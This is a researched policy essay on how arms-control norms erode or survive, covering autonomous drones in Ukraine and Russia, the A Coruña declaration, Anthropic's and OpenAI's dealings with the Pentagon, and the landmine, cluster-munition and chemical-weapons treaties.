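Most of what Ukraine has fielded does less than this. CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers and found no full autonomy on the battlefield up to December 2024. Software helped drones to navigate, recognise objects and fly the last stretch to a target, but people decided what to attack. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, out of nearly two million that it built. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote in *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

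McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* reports that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone lost contact with its pilot but still hit a Russian tank, because the pilot had already selected the tank and the software finished the attack. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Ukraine can therefore get much of the military benefit of AI while a person still picks the target.

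The evidence that some Ukrainian drones have chosen their own targets is thinner. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist that about two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any operator and instructions to attack whatever they found. Operators later sent other drones to check and reported that the quadcopters had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this a one-off test and notes that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rules, which gives him a reason to advertise success. McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, doubts that the drones truly selected their targets, since someone had programmed them in advance.

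Officials have made similar claims. McAuliffe reports that Fedorov, by then out of office, described strikes in Crimea by a drone that could choose its targets without contacting a pilot, though Ukraine was not mass-producing it. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, said in July 2026 that both armies were in the early stages of testing such systems in combat, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely.

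Accounts of a single model can also conflict, as they do for the Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone with a range of over 100 miles. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of the defence intelligence firm Janes describes Ukraine sending hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area and letting AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them". In Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes the Hornet as using "target lock", in which the drone continues towards its target after it loses contact with its operator. Dnes.bg also states that Ukraine is not fighting with fully automated weapons. The Hornet may have two modes, or one of these descriptions may be imprecise.

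Interceptors are a less troubling case. In 2026 Ukraine shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with an interceptor that automated 95 percent of the process, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. prm.ua's *Ukrainian drones are already autonomously shooting down shaheeds* explains that after the operator clicks, the interceptor follows the Shahed, recognises it and aims by itself. A Shahed has nobody on board, so the main objection to autonomous weapons, that machines should not decide to kill people, hardly applies.

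Ukraine probably uses many drones that finish an attack on a target a person chose, and it has probably tried a few that select targets without a person's input.

### Whether this is dilution

The case for calling this dilution starts with the ministry's rule that a person must verify the target. If Fedorov's account of the strikes in Crimea is accurate, either the strikes were exempt, someone broke the rule, or officials have begun to accept less as verification.

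Members could keep claiming that a human chose the target while that person decides less and less. A pilot who marks one truck can make this claim. So can an officer who sends Hornet drones to a supply road with software that recognises Russian military trucks, although no person saw the truck before the drone hit it. Even the officer who launched the quadcopters near Bakhmut could say that he chose a stretch of front line with only Russian soldiers in it.

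The opposing argument is that Ukraine has stayed well within what the text it endorsed allows. The text bans no weapon, and its endorsers "invite" governments and companies to follow its recommendations. The Association of Reintegration of Crimea, a Ukrainian group, reads the text as mainly requiring that humans answer for the consequences of using AI. An officer who launches a self-targeting drone can still answer for it. If the army had also tested the drone, reviewed its legality and trained its crews, it could plausibly claim to have followed every paragraph. The Bakhmut test also came well before Ukraine endorsed the text in 2026.

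The second argument is stronger when applied to the declaration. Ukraine has not diluted the A Coruña text, because the text already permitted nearly everything Ukraine is known or alleged to have done. The ministry's rule is a better place to look for erosion. The ministry will have diluted the rule if it keeps it but decides that choosing a patrol area counts as verifying a target. If it instead repeals the rule and explains why, Ukraine will have changed its policy openly.

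Ukraine could make this change without repealing anything, since it has little formal policy on autonomous weapons. CSIS found no definition of an autonomous weapon in Ukrainian law or policy, and UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine still has no official framework for deploying such weapons.

Russia's disregard for the norm would be harder to blame, since jamming alone gives Ukraine a reason to automate. But a minister who wanted to drop the final human check could use Russian practice as an excuse. For example, the minister could quote Beskrestnov's claim, reported in UA.NEWS's *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, that Ukraine detects dozens of drones with autonomous capabilities every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector alone.

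### The same drone either way

Other members would struggle to notice such a change. Ukrainian firms often sell autonomy as a module, a small chip with software and sometimes a camera, that fits many kinds of drone. Software may be the only difference between a module that waits for a person to mark a target and one that doesn't, and witnesses on the ground can't see software.

Investigators can sometimes tell from wreckage whether a drone chose its own target. In July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer and no communication antenna in the debris, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could also read the object-recognition code because the Russians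 had not encrypted it. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the general area and that its software had then picked the exact target, probably some propane tanks.

Writers disagreed about whether to call the drone fully autonomous. Ruberry (2026) did so in the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. McAuliffe wrote of "partial autonomy", although she too described software choosing the final strike point.

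Investigators will rarely have evidence this good. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its onboard AI software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also stop anyone from checking how a captured drone chose its target. A missing antenna proves that nobody could call the drone back, but someone may still have loaded a picture of the target before launch. If the drone has an antenna, someone could have intervened, but that doesn't prove anyone did. The side that recovers the wreckage is also usually the side the drone attacked, and it has reasons to describe the weapon as lawless.

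The army's own records could settle many of these questions. Endorsers of the 2026 text encourage each other to keep audit trails, but they have given no state the right to read another's. An inspector with access could confirm the settings on the day of the visit, but a technician could change them that evening, much more easily than an army could replace landmines it had destroyed.

A member that dilutes the rule in secret risks little, since other members cannot object to what they don't know about. The norm may be damaged most later, when a narrow reading that one army has quietly used for years becomes public and nobody objects.

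### Fighting alongside allies that never joined

A member may also loosen a rule to avoid a quarrel with an ally outside the treaty. Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention already lets members take part in military operations with states that have not joined and might use the banned weapons. Members must not use the weapons themselves, or expressly ask for their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. They must also make their best efforts to discourage others from using them.

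In July 2023 the United States decided to send cluster munitions to Ukraine. Neither country had joined the convention banning them, so neither broke a promise. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, had signed the convention as foreign minister in 2008. He said he still opposed the weapons, but that Germany could not stand in America's way in the current situation. This hardly seems a best effort to discourage their use. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, did at least restate publicly that his country discouraged their use.

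Campaigners later reported that some of the munitions had come from American stocks in Germany and crossed German territory. The convention forbids members to assist anyone in a banned activity, but does not mention transit. Many members think the ban on assistance covers transit, and a smaller number disagree. A government in Germany's position can therefore let a shipment through and still claim to comply.

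In November 2024 the United States agreed to send landmines to Ukraine, which raised the same question more sharply. Ukraine and all five of its western neighbours, from Poland to Moldova, were then members of the landmine treaty, so mines travelling overland from the west had to cross at least one of those neighbours. The landmine treaty also forbids assistance but does not mention transit.

AI will make assistance harder to define. Suppose a Norwegian radar sends data to an American system, the system picks a target, and an American drone destroys it. No Norwegian approved the strike, but it might not have happened without Norway's data. The 2026 text does not address this case. In 2025, NATO bought a version of Maven, an American platform that uses AI to help plan operations and find targets. Allies that share such a platform will find it awkward to apply different standards of human control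 to its output, and the strictest member will face the most pressure to adjust.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and OpenAI

A company that sells AI to an army can face a choice much like a member's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was supplying the American military through Maven but refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Hiebert describes as a ban on business with the military's contractors and suppliers. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude from its systems. Within hours of the designation, according to press reports Hiebert cites, American forces were relying on Claude for operations in Iran.

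Anthropic objected to the use of its models in weapons because they were unreliable, not to military work as such. It would refuse only until the models could be trusted not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. Its objection was similar to that of the survey respondents who disliked autonomous drones because they might hit the wrong people, and better models could in principle remove it.

The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials denied planning either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out, and argued that a private supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. Their argument was reasonable, because voters and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, but not a company for its terms of service, and commanders do not want to discover a contractual restriction during a battle. It is a stronger argument for choosing another supplier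 than for blacklisting Anthropic, and Hiebert reports that legal experts expected the government's case to fail in court.

The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the same day, and the executive who oversaw OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest within days. OpenAI's head of national security defended the contract by arguing that it confined the models to the cloud, whereas autonomous weapons need AI running on the device itself. That restriction would stop an OpenAI model from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link, but it would not by itself prevent a model in a data centre from choosing a target and sending the coordinates to a weapon that was still connected.

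OpenAI also published part of the contract. The excerpt permits all lawful uses but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI maintained that this held the Pentagon to the standards in force at signing, even if the Pentagon later relaxed them. But the main standard then was Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate human judgement and does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause may rule out very little.

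## Condemnation, law and habit: what keeps members complying

Some members refuse a forbidden weapon even though they would gain something from it, and even though military need, changing opinion, imitation and loose wording all give them reasons to relax the rule. In terms of the condition for staying, something must be keeping S or V high for these members.

### Four forces and how to recognise them

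When states condemn another state for using a forbidden weapon, they make its use less attractive and tell each other that the rule still stands. Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie argued in 1986 that what a violation means for a norm depends heavily on how other states judge it and respond. Governments criticise their enemies anyway, so condemnation of an enemy is weak evidence that the norm matters. A government's objection to a friend's conduct is better evidence, as is a violator's effort to hide its own.

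Domestic law makes a rule harder to drop. The landmine treaty requires members to punish violations at home, and under Britain's Landmines Act of 1998 a person who uses an antipersonnel mine can go to prison for up to 14 years. A British minister who wanted mines would have to persuade Parliament first. The United States never joined the treaty and controls its mines through policy alone. Abramson reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the Biden administration's restrictions with a memo on 2 December 2025. Evidence of domestic law at work would include plans that government lawyers stopped, or a government that had to wait for a vote.

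Military training can turn a rule into a habit. The ICRC's 2018 study *The Roots of Restraint in War* found that teaching soldiers the law works better when instructors tie it to the soldiers' own values. If a drone crew still refused to fire without a confirmed target, late in a losing battle and with no officer watching, that would be good evidence of such a habit, unlike answers in a classroom.

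A new rule also gains support from older ones. Campaigners against landmines argued that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, which tied their ban to the older duty to spare civilians. A government that rejects the ban has to explain how it will protect civilians without it. The older rule still has influence when a state that drops the specific rule accepts the general one and tries to show that it complies.

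Finally, officials may refuse a weapon because using it would conflict with how they see their country. This is the hardest force to observe, since ministers can cite national values in speeches whatever their real reasons. Internal papers would be more convincing evidence, especially if they showed officials dismissing an option before anyone had worked out its military benefits.

### Whether norms die

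Scholars disagree about how much non-compliance these forces can withstand. In *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012), Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued that a norm degenerates if non-compliance becomes the rule rather than the exception. Simmons and Jo's *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) summarises their argument as saying that erosion begins when a state actively violates the norm and nobody sanctions that state.

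Under a 1936 protocol, the main naval powers promised that their submarines would get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Germany soon ignored this rule in the Second World War, and within hours of Pearl Harbor the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, in which submarines sink merchant ships without warning. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not count this towards his sentence, partly because the British and American navies had done similar things. These breaches were all by members of the protocol, not by states outside it, but the judges' decision still shows how hard it is to punish a violation once the would-be enforcers have committed it too.

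In *How Norms Die* (2014), Christopher Kutz described the norms against torture and assassination as dead or dying in American policy. After the attacks of September 2001, American interrogators tortured detainees, and the United States used drones to kill named suspects abroad, although presidential orders had banned assassination since the 1970s.

Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, dispute claims that four norms have died: those against mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare and torture, and the norm that states should formally declare war. They found that each norm had instead become obsolete, or that states had replaced or modified it. They attribute the mistaken claims to two research habits. Researchers study each norm alone, although it belongs to a larger structure of rules that can support it, and they treat compliance as the main sign of strength, although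 norms can recover even after a great deal of non-compliance.

Of Kutz's two examples, the norm against torture has since recovered at least partly, with help from domestic law, while a looser rule has replaced the norm against assassination. President Obama banned the harsh interrogation methods in 2009, and Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law in 2015. President Trump praised torture, but his first administration did not revive the interrogation programme. Targeted killing continued under presidents of both parties, who justified it as self-defence.

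Percy and Sandholtz are right that a count of violations is a poor measure of whether a norm has survived. But they count a norm as dead only when it no longer exists in any form, so a norm that survives by modification may still have eroded badly. Suppose members modified a ban on autonomous weapons until it permitted any drone that a lawyer had reviewed. The ban would have survived by their standard, although it would no longer prevent what its founders wanted to prevent.

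Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann make a more useful distinction between disputes over application, where both sides accept a rule but disagree about what it requires in a given case, and disputes over validity, where one side denies that the rule is right. They argue that disputes over validity are more dangerous to a norm, while disputes over application can even strengthen it by clarifying its meaning.

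The landmine treaty has recently faced disputes over both when the ban applies and whether it is right. Ukraine claimed that it could suspend the treaty during an invasion, which is a dispute about application. Poland told the other members that disarmament cannot be one-sided, which comes close to denying that the ban is right for a state in its position. Yet Ukraine was the one already laying mines. A dispute over application is harmless only if the other members eventually reject interpretations that would make the rule meaningless.

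### Measuring strength by the variety of supporters

Simmons and Jo say researchers are converging on three kinds of evidence for a norm's strength: the written rules, what states do, and how others respond to violations. They propose a fourth, the variety of the norm's supporters. A rule with varied supporters is harder to dismiss as one region's preference, and a single shock is less likely to hit all its supporters at once.

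Suppose ten members each have a 10 percent chance of leaving a treaty within a decade. If their reasons for leaving are unrelated, the chance that more than half of them leave is about 1 in 7,000. If they all fear the same enemy and would leave together, it is 1 in 10. On average one member leaves in both cases, but the treaty is in serious danger of collapse only in the second.

The five states that left the landmine treaty all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and the threat from Russia that drove them out hardly affected members such as Peru and Zambia. By contrast, many endorsers of the A Coruña declaration are European, and a Russian attack on a NATO country would raise the threat to most of those European states at once. The states that voted at the UN for treaty negotiations are far more varied, though their vote committed them to less than endorsing the declaration does.

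Simmons and Jo applied their method to the norm that people who commit genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity should face punishment. They looked at public opinion and rebel groups as well as governments. About 60 of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015 had made written humanitarian commitments. Simmons and Jo concluded that the core norm was robust, but that states still disputed where and through which courts it should apply.

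### Sarin in Syria

The norm against chemical weapons has been tested harder than most. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans even possessing such weapons, but it had accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans using them in war.

President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line a year earlier. The British parliament voted against taking part in strikes, and Obama asked Congress for approval he seemed unlikely to get. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its arsenal instead. Syria joined the convention within weeks of the attack, and international teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

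The government of Bashar al-Assad held some chemical weapons back and used them in smaller attacks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons*. Other states responded unevenly. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. Simmons and Jo note that only 58 states had co-sponsored it, nearly 70 percent of them European. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, and struck again with Britain and France a year later. In 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any member. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

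### Whether the use of chemical weapons spread

Other governments have used chemical weapons since 2013, or face credible accusations that they did.

| Accused user | Status in the convention | Conduct | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syria, 2013 | Non-member | Sarin against a rebel-held area | Threat of force, then disarmament |
| North Korea, 2017 | Non-member | Killing of Kim Jong-nam with VX, a nerve agent | American sanctions |
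| Syria, 2017–18 | Member | Sarin and chlorine attacks | Missile strikes, loss of voting rights |
| Russia, 2018 | Member | Poisoning of Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent | Expulsion of diplomats by more than twenty countries |
| Sudan, 2024 | Member | Battlefield use, according to the United States | American sanctions |

The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent and riot-control gas against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denies.

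The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, concludes from the Syrian, Russian and North Korean cases that the norm is eroding fast. It blames inconsistent enforcement and the relative ease of making these weapons. Its strongest evidence is that members have broken their own promises. Under the definition used here, those breaches count as erosion whether or not an outsider caused them. Assad also kept power for eleven years after Ghouta, so another ruler could conclude that a government can survive the penalties.

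It is much harder to show that Syria's use as a non-member caused the later cases. Russia and North Korea had developed their nerve agents long before 2013, and they used them to poison individuals, whereas Syria attacked whole neighbourhoods. The convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so it already covered Novichok, although the institute describes the agent as exploiting a loophole because it was not on the convention's lists. After the Skripal attack, members agreed to add agents of this type to the lists.

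All the accused governments denied the charge. None argued that sarin was an acceptable weapon, and no state has left the convention. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023, ten years after Ghouta. American officials could have stopped during that decade if Syria's example had convinced them that chemical weapons were becoming normal again.

An earlier case suggests that a norm can survive unpunished use. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents throughout much of its war with Iran in the 1980s, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. The international response was weak. Yet in January 1993 about 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which was far stricter than the protocol Iraq had broken. Iraq's attacks may have helped the campaign for the convention by reminding governments what the weapons do.

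The chemical weapons record therefore shows some erosion of the norm among members, but little sign that defection by outside states caused it. The record applies only partly to AI. Chemical attacks leave traces that laboratories can identify, and the institute judges that the later Syrian attacks were largely ineffective militarily. Most of the governments that gave up chemical weapons no longer needed them. Autonomous drones leave less evidence than chemical attacks and may be much more useful.

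### How members answered the landmine exits

The members of the landmine treaty met in Geneva from 1 to 5 December 2025, after five of them had given notice to leave. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the meeting "noted with regret" that the five had decided to withdraw, "exercising their national sovereignty", and called the exits a setback. It also noted their reasons and their promises to respect humanitarian law. Some members asked the five to change their minds, but the agreed text included no such request.

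After the meeting adopted the report, New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the text was too weak and did not reflect the exits' significant repercussions for the treaty's aims, according to Abramson. The wording may have been mild because all five departing states were still members and their delegates took part in the meeting that was judging them.

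Members were firmer with Ukraine, which did not attend. The report affirms that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations". Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia had sent the UN formal objections to Ukraine's suspension, and Ireland had objected to Ukraine directly. Norway and Belgium objected even though they were arming Ukraine in a war for its survival, which is better evidence of commitment than another condemnation of Russia.

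Campaigners had pressed for this kind of wording. ICBL told the meeting that saying the treaty "did not foresee" suspension would not be enough, because its negotiators had foreseen it. In 1997 they had considered a temporary exception for wars against a state outside the treaty and ruled it out, so they had already decided that an enemy's refusal to join should not release a member from its promise. In Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, a director of the mine-clearance charity warned that accepting a suspension would have "opened a back door" for other countries in wartime.

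The members' decision protected the meaning of the rule, but it has not stopped Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used newly assembled mines, including types delivered by drone.

Members responded differently to withdrawals, which is uncomfortable for the treaty's supporters. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines. The meeting responded to Poland with regret, but flatly rejected Ukraine's suspension because the treaty permits withdrawal but not suspension. Members seem to have judged illegality more severely than danger to civilians, so S was probably low for a state that left by the proper procedure.

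No further state had left by late November 2026, when Human Rights Watch counted 162 members. One was Lebanon, which had just joined even though its main adversary, Israel, remains outside. Lebanon could hardly expect mines to stop the Israeli air force, and it has spent decades clearing mines from its own land, so its B was probably low and its V high.

### Whether the public would punish violators

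Governments may condemn violations more readily if their voters care about them. Lupu and Wallace (2024), in *The Laws of War and Public Support for Foreign Combatants*, tested whether voters care by surveying about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain and France. Respondents read about a civil war in an unnamed country. The researchers separately varied whether the government and the rebels were described as "following" or "violating" international laws on how to fight.

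On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of a side was about 0.55 to 0.60 if it followed the law and 0.35 to 0.40 if it broke the law. Respondents apparently disapproved of violations partly because they thought them immoral and partly because they thought they hurt a side's reputation. Their disapproval did not depend on whether the other side also broke the law.

Their willingness to act was weaker. Respondents rated economic policy from 1 (strong support for sanctions) to 7 (strong support for aid), with 4 meaning their country should do nothing. Americans averaged 5.0 for a foreign government that followed the law and 4.5 for one that violated it, while Britons averaged 5.0 and 4.2. Both averages for violators were above 4, so the average respondent wanted to help violators less but did not want to punish them. Support for sending troops to help either side never passed 17 percent.

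In a follow-up survey of 549 Americans in 2024, a foreign government's compliance mattered more to respondents when important American interests were at stake. Compliance raised approval of the government by 20 points on a 100-point scale when respondents read that important interests were involved, compared with 10 points when the interests were minor.

These results are modestly encouraging for a norm that some states ignore, because they suggest that publics judge each side by its own conduct. But respondents were judging foreigners, whereas Americans in the Gallup poll who considered their own country's weapons became more supportive once they heard that others were developing them. Respondents in the experiment were also told explicitly that a side was breaking the law. Most uses of autonomous weapons break no treaty, so a newspaper could not truthfully report this about them.

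### What a non-binding declaration can draw on

The A Coruña declaration gives its endorsers little basis for condemning one another. When the landmine treaty's members responded to Ukraine, they could cite a text that bans mines under any circumstances, and they had an annual meeting where they could raise it. They also have a procedure for asking a member to explain itself, and had begun to use it after mines injured Thai soldiers near the Cambodian border. If an endorser of the AI declaration fields a drone that selects its own targets, it can reply that its human involvement was "appropriate". The other endorsers could reduce this problem without a treaty by jointly announcing, before such a case arises, which uses they would consider inappropriate.

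Any government can write limits on military AI into domestic law. The declaration does not require this, and most existing limits are policies, like the Pentagon's directive, that a minister can replace as quickly as Hegseth replaced the rules on mines. A country's restraint would be much more durable if its parliament passed a law requiring human approval for attacks on people, even if no other state did the same.

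The declaration encourages training for operators, so habit could also help. But operators can only form a habit of checking targets if the weapon gives them something to check. If an army buys drones without an approval step, or gives crews ten seconds to press a button, its soldiers will get used to trusting the machine. Design decisions may therefore matter more than legal training in forming this habit.

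The duty to spare civilians is the declaration's strongest support because it already binds every state. When an autonomous drone kills people at a petrol station, any government can condemn the attack without proving that a separate norm on AI exists. But the duty gives no grounds for objecting to a drone that reliably finds and kills only enemy soldiers, so anyone who objects to such a drone has to defend human control for its own sake.

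The summits' phrase "responsible AI" appeals to most governments' image of themselves as responsible, and the declaration lets them keep that image while giving up almost nothing. The image would probably restrain a government more if the government had already given something up for it, for example by turning down a self-targeting weapon that its generals wanted. Few endorsers are likely to have faced that choice yet.

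## How a ban can restrain states that never joined

Members of a coalition find it easier to keep a norm when states outside it use the forbidden weapon less, even if those states sign nothing and don't stop completely. With the earlier invented numbers, a member with an exposure of 6 percent stays if its rival abstains and leaves if the rival uses the weapon freely. If the weapon's value to this member rises evenly from 60 to 100 with the rival's use, the member stays as long as the rival keeps its use below about 58 percent of the maximum.

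Partial restraint by outsiders also slows imitation among members. In the example of ten members and two outsiders, the norm collapsed because one member was willing to break it after seeing only two other states do so. If either outsider had held back, that member would have kept to the norm, and so would the other nine.

### Bower's account

Bower (2015), in *Norms without the great powers*, tried to explain how treaties can work without the United States, China, India and Russia, even though prominent theories of international relations suggest that rules depend on powerful states to create and enforce them. Bower argued that law is also a social practice in which states explain their conduct to each other by appealing to rules, and that a new treaty joins older rules and expectations that outsiders already accept.

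The United States had long accepted that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers. It also accepted the 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts mines without banning them. When more than 120 states then declared that no antipersonnel mine was acceptable, American officials argued that American mines were safer because they switched themselves off. They did not simply reply that the United States had not signed, because that would have sounded like indifference to civilians.

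An outsider that argues this way has accepted the coalition's reason for the ban without accepting the ban itself. It then has trouble defending mines that stay active for decades, so it gives those up and complies in part. Critics judge its next decision against the new baseline, so returning to the old policy draws more criticism than never having changed it.

This should work best on governments that want other states to see them as law-abiding. Myanmar's generals, who have used landmines year after year, seem to feel little need to justify doing so.

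### Fewer users, producers and sellers

Bower's evidence is that states outside the ban changed their behavior along with members. Fifteen governments used antipersonnel mines in 1998, but by the time he wrote, only about two a year did. The number of states producing mines fell from at least 50 to 12, and nobody had confirmed a transfer between states since 1997.

The first two figures overstate the effect on outsiders, because they include states that joined. Roughly forty countries gave up production, but most were members that had promised to do so. Only a handful, such as Egypt, Israel and Nepal, stopped without joining.

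The end of the trade is better evidence, since outsiders remained free to sell mines to each other. But exporters may have stopped either because they came to see the trade as shameful or because they ran out of customers after more than 150 states promised not to buy. In the second case, the coalition would have restrained exporters by shrinking the market, even if Russia and China had not changed their views on mines.

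The Landmine Monitor, the yearly survey by the campaign behind the treaty, has since recorded a partial reversal.

| Measure | Late 1990s | Bower, 2015 | Latest figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments using antipersonnel mines | 15 | About 2 a year | 4 non-members, and Ukraine |
| States producing them or keeping the option | At least 50 | 12 | 15 |
| Transfers between states | Regular trade | None confirmed since 1997 | American mines sent to Ukraine |

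The four non-members in the 2026 edition are Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) still listed 12 producers, so the number had not fallen in the decade after Bower wrote. It has now risen to 15, partly because Poland left the treaty and was added to the list. Only five of the 15 (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing mines.

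These counts don't measure how many mines each state lays. A researcher at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025) explained that Iran mined its border with Pakistan, and that North Korea mined the demilitarised zone between it and the South. Each counts as one user, and so does Russia, which has laid mines across a large part of Ukraine. In 2025 Myanmar had 1,891 of the world's 6,929 recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants, though armed groups there lay mines too.

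### The United States, from 1991 to 2022

The United States is the main case for Bower's theory because it is powerful, stayed outside the treaty and still changed its behavior. In the 1991 Gulf War, its forces scattered about 118,000 mines of all kinds. Its only known use of antipersonnel mines since then was in Afghanistan in 2002, when Special Operations troops laid them while waiting for a helicopter (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

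The US Congress imposed a moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and kept renewing it. American factories stopped making them in 1997. That September, at the Mine Ban Treaty negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-vehicle mines. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty.

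Later presidents changed the policy four times before 2025, each time while staying outside the treaty.

| Year | President | Where American forces could use antipersonnel mines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Bush | Anywhere, if the mines self-destruct; older types in Korea until the end of 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama | Korean Peninsula only |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if the mines self-destruct |
| 2022 | Biden | Korean Peninsula only |

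Obama moved closer to the mine ban treaty than any other US president. The Stimson Center notes that his administration promised to destroy mines it did not need for Korea, not to help other countries break the ban, and to work towards joining.

The mine ban treaty influenced the design of Spider, a US Army mine system, even though the United States had no duty to comply with it. The Army designed Spider so that a soldier would watch an area by remote sensor and decide whether to set off a charge. The original design also had a setting that let the victim set it off, which would have made it a banned mine. The Army dropped that setting after campaigners and members of Congress objected, leaving the United States with a weapon that the treaty would allow.

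### Russia's return to mass use

Russia's conduct in Ukraine counts against Bower's third step, that partial compliance makes it harder to go back. Russian diplomats had said for years that they shared the goal of a world without mines, while defending mines as a cheap way to guard borders. Russia also belongs to the 1996 protocol. Yet once its army needed to hold a long front, it used mines on an enormous scale.

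Russian troops do not seem to have been very embarrassed either. At the Geneva press conference, the researcher said that since late 2023 Russian forces had posted pictures online that indicated they were dropping at least four types of antipersonnel mine from drones. A government that feared the stigma would probably have told its soldiers not to post them.

Russia is a weak test of the theory in one respect, because it had never restrained itself as much as the United States had. It had used mines in Chechnya and kept its factories and stockpile, so it had little restraint to give up.

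### The American transfers of 2024

On 20 November 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) credited the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers" of antipersonnel mines. That same week, American officials confirmed that the United States would send such mines to Ukraine. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch (2025) shows mine survivors protesting the decision at the treaty's review conference in Cambodia.

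The transfers ended the strongest run in Bower's data, but the Biden administration's defense of them fits his account. The administration kept its rule against transfers and called the decision a "limited exception", Abramson reports. Officials stressed that the mines would become inert within weeks and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in densely populated areas, but they didn't argue that mines are an ordinary weapon.

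Even so, the United States was helping a treaty member break its promise. Civilians were somewhat safer if the American mines deactivated themselves, but the careful wording did nothing to strengthen the treaty.

### The memo of December 2025

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed his landmine memo (Department of War, 2025) on 2 December 2025, while the treaty's members were meeting in Geneva. He called mines a "force multiplier" that could help American troops against larger armies. He let regional commanders approve their use, removed the geographic limits and stopped the destruction of working mines. He also gave officials 90 days to recommend a permanent policy.

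The memo's interim rules are not a return to 1991. American forces still may not use persistent mines, meaning those that neither self-destruct nor switch themselves off. Every mine must self-destruct within 30 days of being laid and have a backup that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. Commanders may authorise mines only in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and must report their decision to the Secretary. Troops must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The memo permits transfers only as American law provides, although that law had not prevented the transfers of 2024.

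Much of this dates from the first Trump administration. The Department of Defense's 2020 policy has the same 30-day limit and almost the same sentence on geography. The requirement that mines switch themselves off has stayed in place through five presidential policies since 2004, while the rule on where troops may use them has changed with the party in power.

Bower's account explains the first of these patterns better than the second. Hegseth defended the mines by claiming that they pose little lasting danger to civilians, so he accepted the reason behind the ban. But he cited only the 1996 mine protocol, which the United States has joined, and not the 1997 ban. The older rules that outsiders already accepted may help a new treaty influence them, as Bower argues, but they also give outsiders a respectable position to fall back on.

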